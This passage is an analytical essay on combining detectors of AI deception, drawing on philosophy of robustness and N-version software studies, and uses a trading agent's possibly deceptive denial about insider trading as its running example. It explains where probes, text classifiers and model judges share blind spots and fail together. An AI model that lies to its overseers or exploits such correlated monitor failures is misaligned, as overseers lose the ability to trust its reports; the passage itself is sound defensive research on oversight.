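Let H be the hypothesis that the murderer comes from La Jolla. Of the 50 La Jolla suspects, 30 (60%) are blond, compared with 20 (40%) of the 50 others. Since 30 of the 50 blond suspects come from La Jolla, the hair alone raises the probability of H from 50% to 60%. The figures for type A blood are the same, so the blood type alone also raises it to 60%.

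But the murderer has both traits. Only 10 suspects from La Jolla do, compared with 20 from elsewhere, so the probability of H is 10/30, or 33%. Each clue alone supports H, but together they count against it. If the traits were conditionally independent, 18 suspects from La Jolla and 8 from elsewhere would have both, and the probability would rise to 69%.

Stegenga and Menon call such evidence "dyssynergystic". The dependence comes from how the two traits are distributed among the suspects, so both tests can be sound and a closer comparison of the laboratories would not reveal it. They suggest that a gang in La Jolla might choose its members by hair colour and blood type. In this population, a suspect matching on only one trait would have been far more useful to the detective, because every such suspect comes from La Jolla.

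Something similar could happen with the trading agent's two detectors. Suppose the text classifier looks for obvious falsehoods and the probe looks for an internal representation of an intention to mislead. When the model plays a villain in a story, both are present, so both detectors flag the answer. Real lies are subtler, and most trigger only one detector. Suppose there are 50 deceptive answers, with the figures in the La Jolla row, and 50 honest answers, of which 20 are lines of role-play and 30 are plain replies. A flag from either detector, when the other's result is unknown, then raises the probability of deception from 50% to 60%, but flags from both lower it to 33%.

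These numbers are as artificial as the murder case, and Stegenga and Menon say they don't mean to suggest that such cases are especially common. The earlier fiction example was a milder case of the same problem, because the dependence came from the mixture of answers and a description of either detector would not have shown it.

### Were they ever independent?

A defender of ontic independence could say that these clues were never independent. Stegenga and Menon consider this reply using another invented case. A nurse reports that a patient is receiving drug X, and a life support machine indicates that the patient is receiving drug Y. Each drug alone improves the chance of survival, but together they form a lethal toxin. The nurse and the machine have nothing relevant in common, yet the defender can argue that the interaction between the drugs makes the two reports dependent.

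Stegenga and Menon allow that one could define ontic independence this way, but think doing so gives up the original idea. Whether two sources are independent would then depend on the causal details of the case and on the hypothesis. For example, the nurse and the machine could be independent sources about which drugs the patient is receiving, but not about whether the patient will live. That brings the concept close to conditional probabilistic independence, which was supposed to be the alternative.

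This reply is convincing, but the change makes ontic independence harder to check for detectors. Reading the two methods sections would no longer be enough, because ontic independence would also depend on how often the detectors err together. Someone who already knew how often that happens would not need to argue from the detectors' construction.

### Agreement or reliability?

Philosophers also disagree about whether agreement among methods is what persuades scientists. Culp holds that it is, and argued in an earlier paper that experimenters had refuted the mesosome, or could have, because results from varied techniques counted against it. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects her account and doubts that agreement has much value as evidence. He thinks microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning". In Stegenga and Menon's summary, this means that one method the microbiologists considered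 more reliable influenced them more than the agreement of several.

Nanninga's recollections partly support Hudson. When Nanninga began, more methods supported the existence of mesosomes than opposed it. His result was strong because he compared fixed and unfixed cells, which gave a reason to distrust all the methods that used fixation.

But he also needed a reason to trust freeze-fracturing, and this part of the history looks more favourable to Culp. The technique was new, and its inventors disagreed with another researcher, Daniel Branton, about where a frozen membrane splits, and therefore about what the pictures showed. To investigate, Nanninga made replicas of both halves of the same fractured bacterium, and examined thin sections of fractured cells by conventional electron microscopy. The results supported Branton. Agreement between methods thus helped establish how to read freeze-fracture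 images, which later counted against the mesosome.

Hudson's view applies to detectors. One detector that flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones has a likelihood ratio of 90. Two independent detectors that each flag 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones have a combined likelihood ratio of only 81 when both flag an answer. If a team can reduce one detector's false alarm rate to 1%, it may gain more than it would by adding a second detector, and it has no reason to let several poor detectors outvote a good one. The team would still need a representative sample of correctly labeled honest answers to know that the false alarm rate is 1%.

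### What a difference can rule out

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews a similar argument among scientists who build models. The biologist Richard Levins proposed that when several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result is probably not due to the simplifications. Orzack and Sober objected that the models might agree because of something they have in common, rather than something about the world. William Wimsatt valued such agreement but warned of "illusory robustness" when people presume independence with little evidence.

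Kuorikoski and colleagues argue more modestly that varying a model is useful because it can show that a result doesn't depend on a particular doubtful assumption. The models can share other assumptions, as long as these are reasonably realistic. Houkes and colleagues add that a large number of modelling frameworks carries no special evidential weight by itself, because whether they share a hidden assumption is an empirical question.

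This defence carries over well to detectors. Each difference between two channels makes some explanations of their agreement less likely and leaves others untouched.

| What differs | Less likely explanation of a joint false alarm | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | An oddity confined to one layer | Both probes recognise the training instruction |
| Training instructions | The wording of one pair of instructions | Both sets of labels count role-play as deception |
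| Source of labels | One labeller's mistakes | The model represents acting a lie and telling one in the same way |
| Probe or text classifier | A confusion in the model's activations | Role-play misleads each detector for its own reasons |

Better training data can't remove the bottleneck in the third row, because a probe has to read the activations of the model it monitors. Nanninga, by contrast, could leave out the osmium tetroxide.

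Two detectors with no shared step would avoid the kind of failure that produced the mesosome, and Stegenga and Menon grant that ontic independence guarantees this. The detectors could still fail as the La Jolla clues do, so having no shared step is not sufficient for conditional independence. It is still a sensible guide to where independence might be found. If the trading agent's boss has to choose a second detector before anyone has measured joint errors, one with different training examples and a different source of labels is a better choice than the same probe moved five layers up. This makes it more likely that the two detectors' false alarms are unrelated, but it doesn't justify multiplying their likelihood ratios.

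## Which explanations of the agreement must the second detector rule out?

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that a second method is usefully different from the first if the difference can rule out a particular rival explanation. The second method must be one that would probably agree with the first if the favoured hypothesis were true, and would probably disagree if the rival explanation were true. How different the methods are overall doesn't matter, so they can be nearly identical as long as they differ in the respect that the rival explanation depends on.

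### Brown's pollen

His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small grains in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown noticed it in 1827 in the pollen of *Clarkia pulchella*. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then suspected the unusual size and shape of the grains, but pollen from other plants moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter. Brown eventually tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and these also moved.

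These experiments had nearly everything in common except the grains. Testing pollen from other species was still useful, because it probably wouldn't have moved if the shape of the *Clarkia* grains had caused the motion. Testing minerals helped rule out a vital force, which could not have moved them. By the time Perrin argued that the motion came from inside the liquid, experimenters had also varied the liquid, the container and the lighting.

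Schupbach states this pattern as formal conditions. Two explanations, H and H′, both account for the results so far, and a reasonable person would accept at most one of them. The next experiment must be almost certain to repeat the result if H is true, and almost certain not to if H′ is true. If the result then appears, it practically eliminates H′ and makes H more probable. The increase depends on how plausible H′ was and how well it explained the earlier results, so eliminating a far-fetched rival raises the probability of H only a little.

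H and H′ can both be true. The trading agent's denial could be a lie even if the probe flagged it only because the denial was about insider trading. The flag would then be correct by luck and give no reason to believe that the agent lied. Schupbach argues that ruling out a rival of this kind normally helps too, because the earlier results can then support H again.

### The objection to independence

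Schupbach objects to condition 4 because a rival hypothesis may explain both results when H is false. This objection applies to Brown's experiments. If a sexual drive in pollen causes the motion, seeing one species' pollen move makes it more likely that the next species' pollen will move too. Schupbach adds that such experiments may not be even close to independent, and that there is no clear reason to think less dependent ones would have helped Perrin more.

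He finds a similar problem in Wimsatt's proposal that different methods should fail independently. An experiment with pollen in water and one with mineral dust in water could both mislead because of the water, so learning that one had misled would be a reason to distrust the other.

Stegenga and Menon accept the point about rivals but reply that they never meant condition 4 to be sufficient on its own. This doesn't answer Brown's pollen example, which violates the condition but is still useful. The two sides are still close, since the four conditions are sufficient for two results to support H more than one does, though the pollen shows that they aren't necessary. The formula that holds for any two detectors covers both cases. In this formula, the value of a second flag depends on how often the second detector flags honest answers that the first has already flagged. That rate is an average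 of the second detector's flag rates under the rival explanations, each weighted by the rival's probability after the first flag. The rate is small only if the second detector is unlikely to flag answers under the most probable rivals.

### Four explanations of one alarm

Suppose a deception probe has flagged the trading agent's denial, and that of 100 flagged answers like it, typically 40 are deceptive. Another 30 are honest answers to role-play prompts, 20 are honest answers about a topic that was common among the deceptive training examples, such as financial crime, and 10 are honest answers that repeat wording from those examples. After this first flag, the probability that the denial is deceptive is 40%.

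The table compares possible second detectors. Each flags 90% of the deceptive answers, 5% of any honest group it can tell apart from deception, and 90% of any honest group it can't.

| Second detector | Separates role-play? | Separates topic? | Separates training wording? | Probability of deception if it also flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at another layer, same training prompts | No | No | No | 40% |
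| Text classifier, same training prompts and labels | No | No | No | 40% |
| Probe trained with role-play labelled honest | Yes | No | No | 56% |
| Probe trained with the same topics in both classes | No | Yes | No | 49% |
| Probe trained on reworded prompts | No | No | Yes | 44% |
| Comparison of the denial with the agent's message log | No | Yes | Yes | 56% |

A second probe trained on the same prompts can't rule out any of the three rival explanations, so its agreement adds no evidence against them. The text classifier can't rule them out either, even though it is an entirely different kind of program. Comparing the denial with the message log needs no training examples, so it avoids the problems of topic and wording. It doesn't rule out fiction, though, because a character in a story can also contradict the log without anyone being deceived.

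The probe trained with role-play labelled honest is far from independent of the first. It flags 28.5 of the 60 honest answers that the first one wrongly flagged, or 47.5%, which is probably much higher than its false alarm rate on honest answers in general. Its agreement is still useful evidence, because it multiplies the odds of deception by 0.9/0.475, or about 1.9.

Several detectors with different weaknesses can together provide stronger evidence than one alone. If the role-play probe, the probe with balanced topics and the probe with reworded prompts all flag the answer, the probability of deception rises from 40% to 56% after the first, 76% after the second and 92% after the third. This assumes that their results are independent within each of the four groups. Three more probes trained on the original prompts would leave the probability at 40%.

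The table's entries are predictions based on how each detector was built, and they can be wrong. For example, Natarajan and colleagues' instruction pair tells the model to pretend in both the honest and the deceptive version, yet probes trained on such pairs often flag role-play. A team should therefore run the second detector on honest role-play and count its false alarms. This is easier than measuring how well it detects strategic deception, because the team can write as much honest role-play as it needs.

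A more serious difficulty is that a team can only test the rival explanations it has thought of. Schupbach's calculation includes a catch-all for all other explanations, and eliminating H′ doesn't eliminate those. Suppose the first probe also flags ten honest answers for a reason nobody has listed, and the three new probes flag these as often as they flag deceptive ones. After three further flags, the probability that an answer is deceptive is then 75% instead of 92%.

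### When repeating the same test is better

A second detector is generally more valuable when it shares fewer weaknesses with the first. This is an instance of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that the thesis has exceptions. Using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how uncertain quantities depend on one another and how probable their values are, they found that positive results from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than the same number of positive results from several independent instruments.

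Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, sets out a simple version of their model. A source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random, but nobody knows which. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 10% of the time whatever the truth is.

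If H is true, two positive reports from one source have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208. If H is false, only an unreliable source can produce them, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008. The likelihood ratio is therefore 26. With two independent sources, each positive report has a ratio of (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1) = 3.5, so the pair has a ratio of 3.5² = 12.25. Two positive reports from the same source therefore have more than twice the likelihood ratio of two from independent sources.

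This is because a source's consistency is evidence that it is reliable. A source that gives positive reports at random, and only a tenth of the time, will rarely give two in a row. If H starts at a probability of 50%, the first positive report raises the probability that the source is reliable from 20% to 56%, and the second raises it to 93%. If the two reports come from different sources, each source ends up only 66% likely to be reliable, because neither has repeated its report.

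In this version of the model, the single source wins whenever

2a + ρ/(1 − ρ) < 1

where ρ is the probability that a source is reliable and a is how often an unreliable one gives a positive report. A source must therefore be more likely unreliable than reliable, and an unreliable one must give positive reports less than half the time. Someone who already trusts both detectors has no reason to expect this exception.

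It also depends heavily on how sources fail. François Claveau objected in 2013 that a faulty scientific instrument usually has a systematic bias. In his model, an unreliable source always gives the same report, so a second positive report from it is certain after the first and adds no information. The next table keeps the 20% chance of reliability and the 10% rate of positive reports among unreliable sources, and changes only how those sources fail.

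| Unreliable sources | Likelihood ratio, one source twice | Likelihood ratio, two sources once each |
|---|---|---|
| All report at random | 26 | 12.25 |
| All are stuck, 10% of them on positive | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| 5% are stuck on positive, the others report at random | 5.75 | 12.25 |

In the last case only one unreliable source in twenty is stuck on positive, and that is enough to make two sources better again.

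A trained probe is much more like Claveau's source than like a random source. Running it again on the same activations gives the same score, so repetition adds no evidence. A language model judge that samples its verdicts can vary between runs. If it flags the trading agent's denial five times in a row, the verdict probably isn't random, but the judge may still flag every denial that mentions a stock tip.

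Osimani and Landes (2023) consider a more realistic kind of error in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. Their reliable instruments make occasional random mistakes, and their biased ones lean towards a positive result without always producing it. The thesis still fails, but under a considerably smaller range of conditions than in the earlier models. In their model, consistent positive results are evidence of reliability only up to the level of consistency a reliable instrument would show. Beyond that, they suggest bias. Suppose a reliable judge would flag a deceptive answer in 90% of runs, with errors unrelated across runs, and a biased judge would flag any answer in 99% of runs. Even if the answer really is deceptive, thirty flags in thirty runs are about 17 times more probable from the biased judge than from the reliable one.

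### Two signs instead of one

The models so far have varied only the source. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier also vary which consequence of the hypothesis is tested. A hypothesis usually has several testable consequences, and each may be absent even when the hypothesis is true. The paper keeps Claveau's stuck sources and compares two reports about one consequence with reports about two different consequences.

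When they vary only the sources, two fully independent sources always confirm H more strongly than one does. Varying the consequences is less dependable. In one of their examples, H starts at 50% and a single source has a 75% chance of being reliable. The source checks for a consequence that has a 33% chance of holding if H is true and a 1% chance if H is false. A positive report raises the probability of H to 79%. If the same source then reports that a second, equally specific consequence also holds, the probability drops to 67%.

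A language model that judges the trading agent's answers could produce this result. Suppose it first reports that the denial contradicts an earlier message, then that the denial contains an invented detail. If a third of deceptive answers have each feature, and the features are unrelated among those answers, only about a ninth have both. But a judge that says yes regardless of the answer would always make both reports. In the example, the probability that the judge has this bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

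The effect can occur even with independent sources. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, two independent sources that check the same consequence raise the probability of H from 50% to 85%, while two that check different consequences raise it only to 79%. The consequence in this example is rare even when H is true, but it almost never occurs when H is false. The main doubt is therefore whether the first source was right, and a second source that confirms the same consequence reduces that doubt. So if the first detector finds a rare sign that almost never appears without deception, it may be better to verify that sign by other means than to look for a different one.

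Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. In their calculations, slightly increasing the variety of consequences fails to increase confirmation at about 28% of the points in the parameter space. They warn against reading such percentages as probabilities, because nothing suggests that real cases are spread evenly over that space.

### Partial independence

Real detectors are usually only partly independent of each other. Claveau found that agreement between two sources can provide less confirmation as they become slightly more independent, even though full independence is always better than none. In his original model, this happens only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier found that it can happen however reliable the sources are if they also check different consequences of the hypothesis.

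These results depend on how one measures partial independence. Claveau's measure runs from δ = 0, where two sources share their state, to δ = 1, where their states are independent. It sets the probability that both are reliable at ρ^(1+δ), with similar expressions for the two kinds of bias. Landes argues that this measure has two inconsistencies and proposes a simpler one. With the new measure, the additional failures disappear in Claveau's model, in Bovens and Hartmann's, and in Osimani and Landes's, but there are still cases where one source gives stronger evidence than two fully independent ones.

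Claveau's measure can behave strangely. Suppose each source has a 98% chance of being reliable, a 1% chance of being stuck on positive and a 1% chance of being stuck on negative. The probability that the first is stuck on positive and the second on negative is 0 when they share their state and 0.01% when they are independent. At δ = 0.5 it is 0.41%, far higher than at either extreme.

A simple mixture has no such bulge. Suppose that the two sources share one state with probability 1 − δ and have independent states with probability δ. The probability of two positive reports is a straight-line function of δ, both when H is true and when it is false. The ratio of two such functions can only rise or only fall as δ goes from 0 to 1. If full independence gives a higher ratio than full dependence, every step towards independence raises the ratio. This mixture also naturally describes two detectors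 that fail together for one known reason and otherwise fail separately.

### Agreement among models and among measurements

Schupbach meant his account to cover theoretical models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the account fits Brownian motion but argues that it fails for an important class of models. Suppose two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways and both predict strong warming. The fact that the real climate will warm can't by itself explain why the computer models predict it. The explanation must also include the fact that both models are adequate for the question, and not merely by luck.

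Harris argues that Schupbach's account fails whether or not the difference in how the models represent clouds matters, even for someone who doesn't know which is the case. If the difference matters, at most one of the models can be adequate in this sense, so the explanation that the account needs is impossible. If it doesn't matter, both models were bound to give the same result, so no rival explanation predicts that they would disagree.

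She compares these situations to questioning people in two rooms about a murder. In Room A, exactly one person saw it and the others can only guess. If several people name the same suspect, their agreement is evidence, even though at most one of them saw the murder. Suppose there are five people and ten equally likely suspects, and those who saw nothing guess at random. Each person who names the same suspect then raises the probability of that suspect's guilt by 18 percentage points, from 10% to 28% after the first answer and to 100% after the fifth, because one of the five must be the witness. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and all of them have agreed to give the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence.

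Room A shows that agreement can count as evidence without fitting Schupbach's conditions. Lehtinen also defends a less demanding view in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. He argues that agreement among models can make a conclusion somewhat more probable by showing that one assumption, which might have been responsible for the result, isn't needed. The models don't have to be fully independent for this, and other false assumptions can remain. Earlier critics, including Harris, objected that agreement achieves nothing unless modellers have tested every doubtful assumption. Lehtinen replies that this objection would be fair if agreement had to make a conclusion highly probable.

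Lehtinen also criticises Schupbach for requiring the next result to be almost certain if H is true. He argues that modellers could be that confident only if they already expected the changed assumption to be irrelevant, and then they would learn almost nothing from the result. This argument is less persuasive for measurements, since someone can be sure that a detector would flag a lie without knowing whether the answer is a lie. But he is right that the result doesn't need to be almost certain. In the example with 100 flagged answers, if the second detector flags 30% of the role-play answers and 70% of every other group, a flag from it still raises the probability of deception from 40% to 48%.

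The experimental side of this debate is the one that applies to detectors, because a flag is an empirical result. Deception in the answer can be part of the reason for the flag, just as a person's weight is part of the reason for the reading on a scale. Two detectors built on different assumptions can both work, so Harris's dilemma doesn't normally arise. It does arise when the two detectors' labels use incompatible definitions of deception, for instance when only one set counts an actor's lines as lies. Then at most one detector can be right in principle about such lines, as in Room A.

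If two probes have both learned to recognise the same training instruction, they will give nearly the same verdict whether or not the trading agent is lying. Someone who knows how they were trained could have predicted the second verdict from the first.

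## How often do separately built systems make the same mistakes?

The error rates in the examples so far were invented. Software engineers have measured real ones because they have long faced a similar problem. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts as correct. This is very reliable if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Some engineers also proposed an easy way to test software, which is to run two versions on many inputs and assume the output is right whenever they agree. Someone who trusts a deception flag because a second detector agrees is making the same assumption.

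Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

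Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their published rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Programs written in different states also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

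Many of the shared faults were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form and see whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

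Knight and Leveson noted that they had tested only one application. They concluded that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, but that it could be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

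### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail on the same inputs. They consider all the programs that competent programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it.

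Now choose two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall probability of a joint failure, average this over the inputs that occur in use:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term, the square of the average failure rate, is how often both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless all inputs that occur in use are equally hard, the variance is positive, and two programs chosen this way will fail together more often than independence predicts, on average over possible pairs.

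Suppose θ is 0.01 on 95% of inputs and 0.4 on the other 5%:

- average failure rate: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 2.95%
- joint failures if independent: 0.0295² = 0.087%
- actual joint failures: 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.81%

The programs fail together about nine times as often as independence would imply, even though their failures on any particular input are unrelated. If the first program fails, the input is probably one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second fails too is 27% instead of 2.95%.

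The same calculation applies to false alarms if θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen detector flags the honest answer x. In the earlier example of detectors that wrongly flag fiction, fiction is the hard input. It causes more joint false alarms than independent errors would produce, even if the teams that trained the detectors had no contact.

Testing can increase the share of errors that separately built systems have in common. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch faults found in only one program more easily than misconceptions shared by several. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines whether they become less diverse as they become more reliable. If two teams refine their deception detectors on the same public test set, both detectors may improve,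 but a larger share of their remaining errors may be common to both.

### When different methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller later allowed for two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability of a joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose each method still has a 40% failure rate on 5% of inputs and 1% on the rest, but the hard inputs for A are easy for B and vice versa. Each program still fails on 2.95% of inputs, but the two fail together on only 0.049%, a little over half the rate expected if their failures were independent.

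The methods must be different and must also tend to fail on different inputs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the formula to one AI system that writes code and another that checks it. If a single kind of difficulty makes both more likely to fail, the covariance can't be negative. Ghanem therefore criticises verification standards that require the checkers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Two organisations can meet all these requirements and still use the same language model, or models trained on the same public code.

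Ghanem also treats independence as a property of a pair, since a checker may share one developer's blind spots but not another's. The order in which people work can remove independence. If the trading agent's boss sees the probe's verdict before reading the conversation, the boss's judgement is no longer independent of the probe.

### Language models repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. They gave the original specification to five agents running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. More than half of these made no errors on a million inputs, but the others often failed on the same inputs.

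| Programs | Number | Expected joint failures | Observed joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |

The number 419 recurs because one mistake dominates. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form an obtuse triangle. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

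Ron and colleagues could compare two programs' failures only if both programs had failed at least once. Among such pairs written in different programming languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent made a modest difference. Failures were identical in 65% of comparable pairs from the same agent and 55% of those from different agents.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), separates the effects of model, language and prompt. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

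If one program fails F1 of the T tests for a problem and another fails F2, the expected number of shared failures is F1 × F2 / T if their failures are independent. Nogueira and colleagues subtracted this from the observed number and divided the difference by the standard deviation expected under independence. For example, if each program fails three of ten tests, the expected number is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so programs that fail the same three tests score (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. A score of 0 means the failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

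The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about two-thirds of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance. Pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower on average than pairs from the same model. Changing the prompt lowered the score by only 0.03, so asking for an unconventional solution did little to make the failures differ.

On tests of extreme or unusual inputs, the average score rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs, but much of the increase may come from the larger number of tests. Each problem had about twice as many of these tests as of the others, and the score equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures would score 3 on ten tests and 4.4 on twenty.

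The baseline also assumes that all tests are equally hard. A positive score can therefore mean that two programs contain the same fault, or only that some tests are hard for every program, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying flaw. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, but these programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged.

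### Models that miss the same questions

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap in question answering. Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so they started from an existing measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement here is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions, which gives k = 0. If they always err on the same questions, k = 1.

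Goel and colleagues changed this in two ways for multiple-choice questions. They no longer count two different wrong answers as agreement, and they use the probabilities that the models assign to every option, not only the top choice. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the form of the equation but redefines both kinds of agreement:

- observed agreement: for each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the products, then average over questions
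- chance agreement: a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

Here a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two models with unrelated errors choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For example, if two fully confident models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3%. If they give the same answer to 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

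Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that one company's reuse of its own models wouldn't distort the result. More accurate models had markedly more similar errors. A preliminary analysis found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend. They also examined models based on Mamba, an architecture without a transformer's attention component, and concluded that changing the architecture in this way may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

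Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, which seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' result. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Goel and colleagues compared only models of similar accuracy, so the findings could both be right. It would be unwise to assume that better models will always fail more alike, or always less alike.

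Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' free-text answers without access to the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A text classifier built from a language model might similarly miss a false statement if it makes the same mistake as the model it monitors.

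### Correlated versions can still help

Voting can improve reliability even when failures are far from independent, a point that Ron and colleagues credit to the software researcher Hatton. In the earlier example, where θ is 0.4 on the hard inputs, one program fails 2.95% of the time, and a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs fails 1.8% of the time. The vote prevents more than a third of failures, but it would fail only 0.26% of the time if the programs failed independently.

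Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful.

Their figures also suggest that most of the improvement came from removing failures the programs did not share. The results for both single programs and groups of three are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote fails on these inputs whenever at least two of its three members are among the 18, which happens in 31% of groups. If so, the shared failures account for 157 of the 387 failures before voting and almost all of the 131 afterwards. Voting nearly eliminated the other failures, most of which came from one very poor program, but reduced the shared ones by only a sixth.

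In Nogueira and colleagues' study, voting raised the proportion of problems solved without error from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. The gain from using three programs was 43% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The next table shows how that percentage depends on what the three programs have in common.

| What varies | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
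|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems where its programs passed the initial screening, and the best pair of models reached 97%. Hudson's argument for relying on the most reliable method applies here.

Adding programs can also raise the failure rate when most of them fail on the hard inputs. Suppose θ is 0.6 instead of 0.4 on those 5% of inputs. One program then fails 3.95% of the time, a vote of three fails 3.27% of the time, and a vote of five fails 3.41% of the time. As more programs are added, the failure rate approaches 5%, because a majority vote of many programs is almost always wrong on the hard inputs and almost always right on the others.

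Engineers can avoid some of these problems by acting when two systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A difference proves that at least one program is wrong, whether or not their failures are independent, but the programs can still agree when both are wrong.

### Different signals and common causes

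Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can establish that two versions fail independently, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Safety engineers therefore look for specific ways several safeguards could fail together.

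Physically separating sensors protects against local causes of failure. Four temperature sensors in four rooms of a power plant are unlikely to burn in the same fire, but all four will miss a fault that doesn't raise the temperature. A pressure sensor might catch that fault because it responds to a different physical effect. Engineers call this use of different effects functional diversity. For the trading agent, a probe at another layer is like another temperature sensor. Comparing the agent's denial with its message log is more like measuring pressure, because the log records what the agent received and doesn't depend on how the model represents deception.

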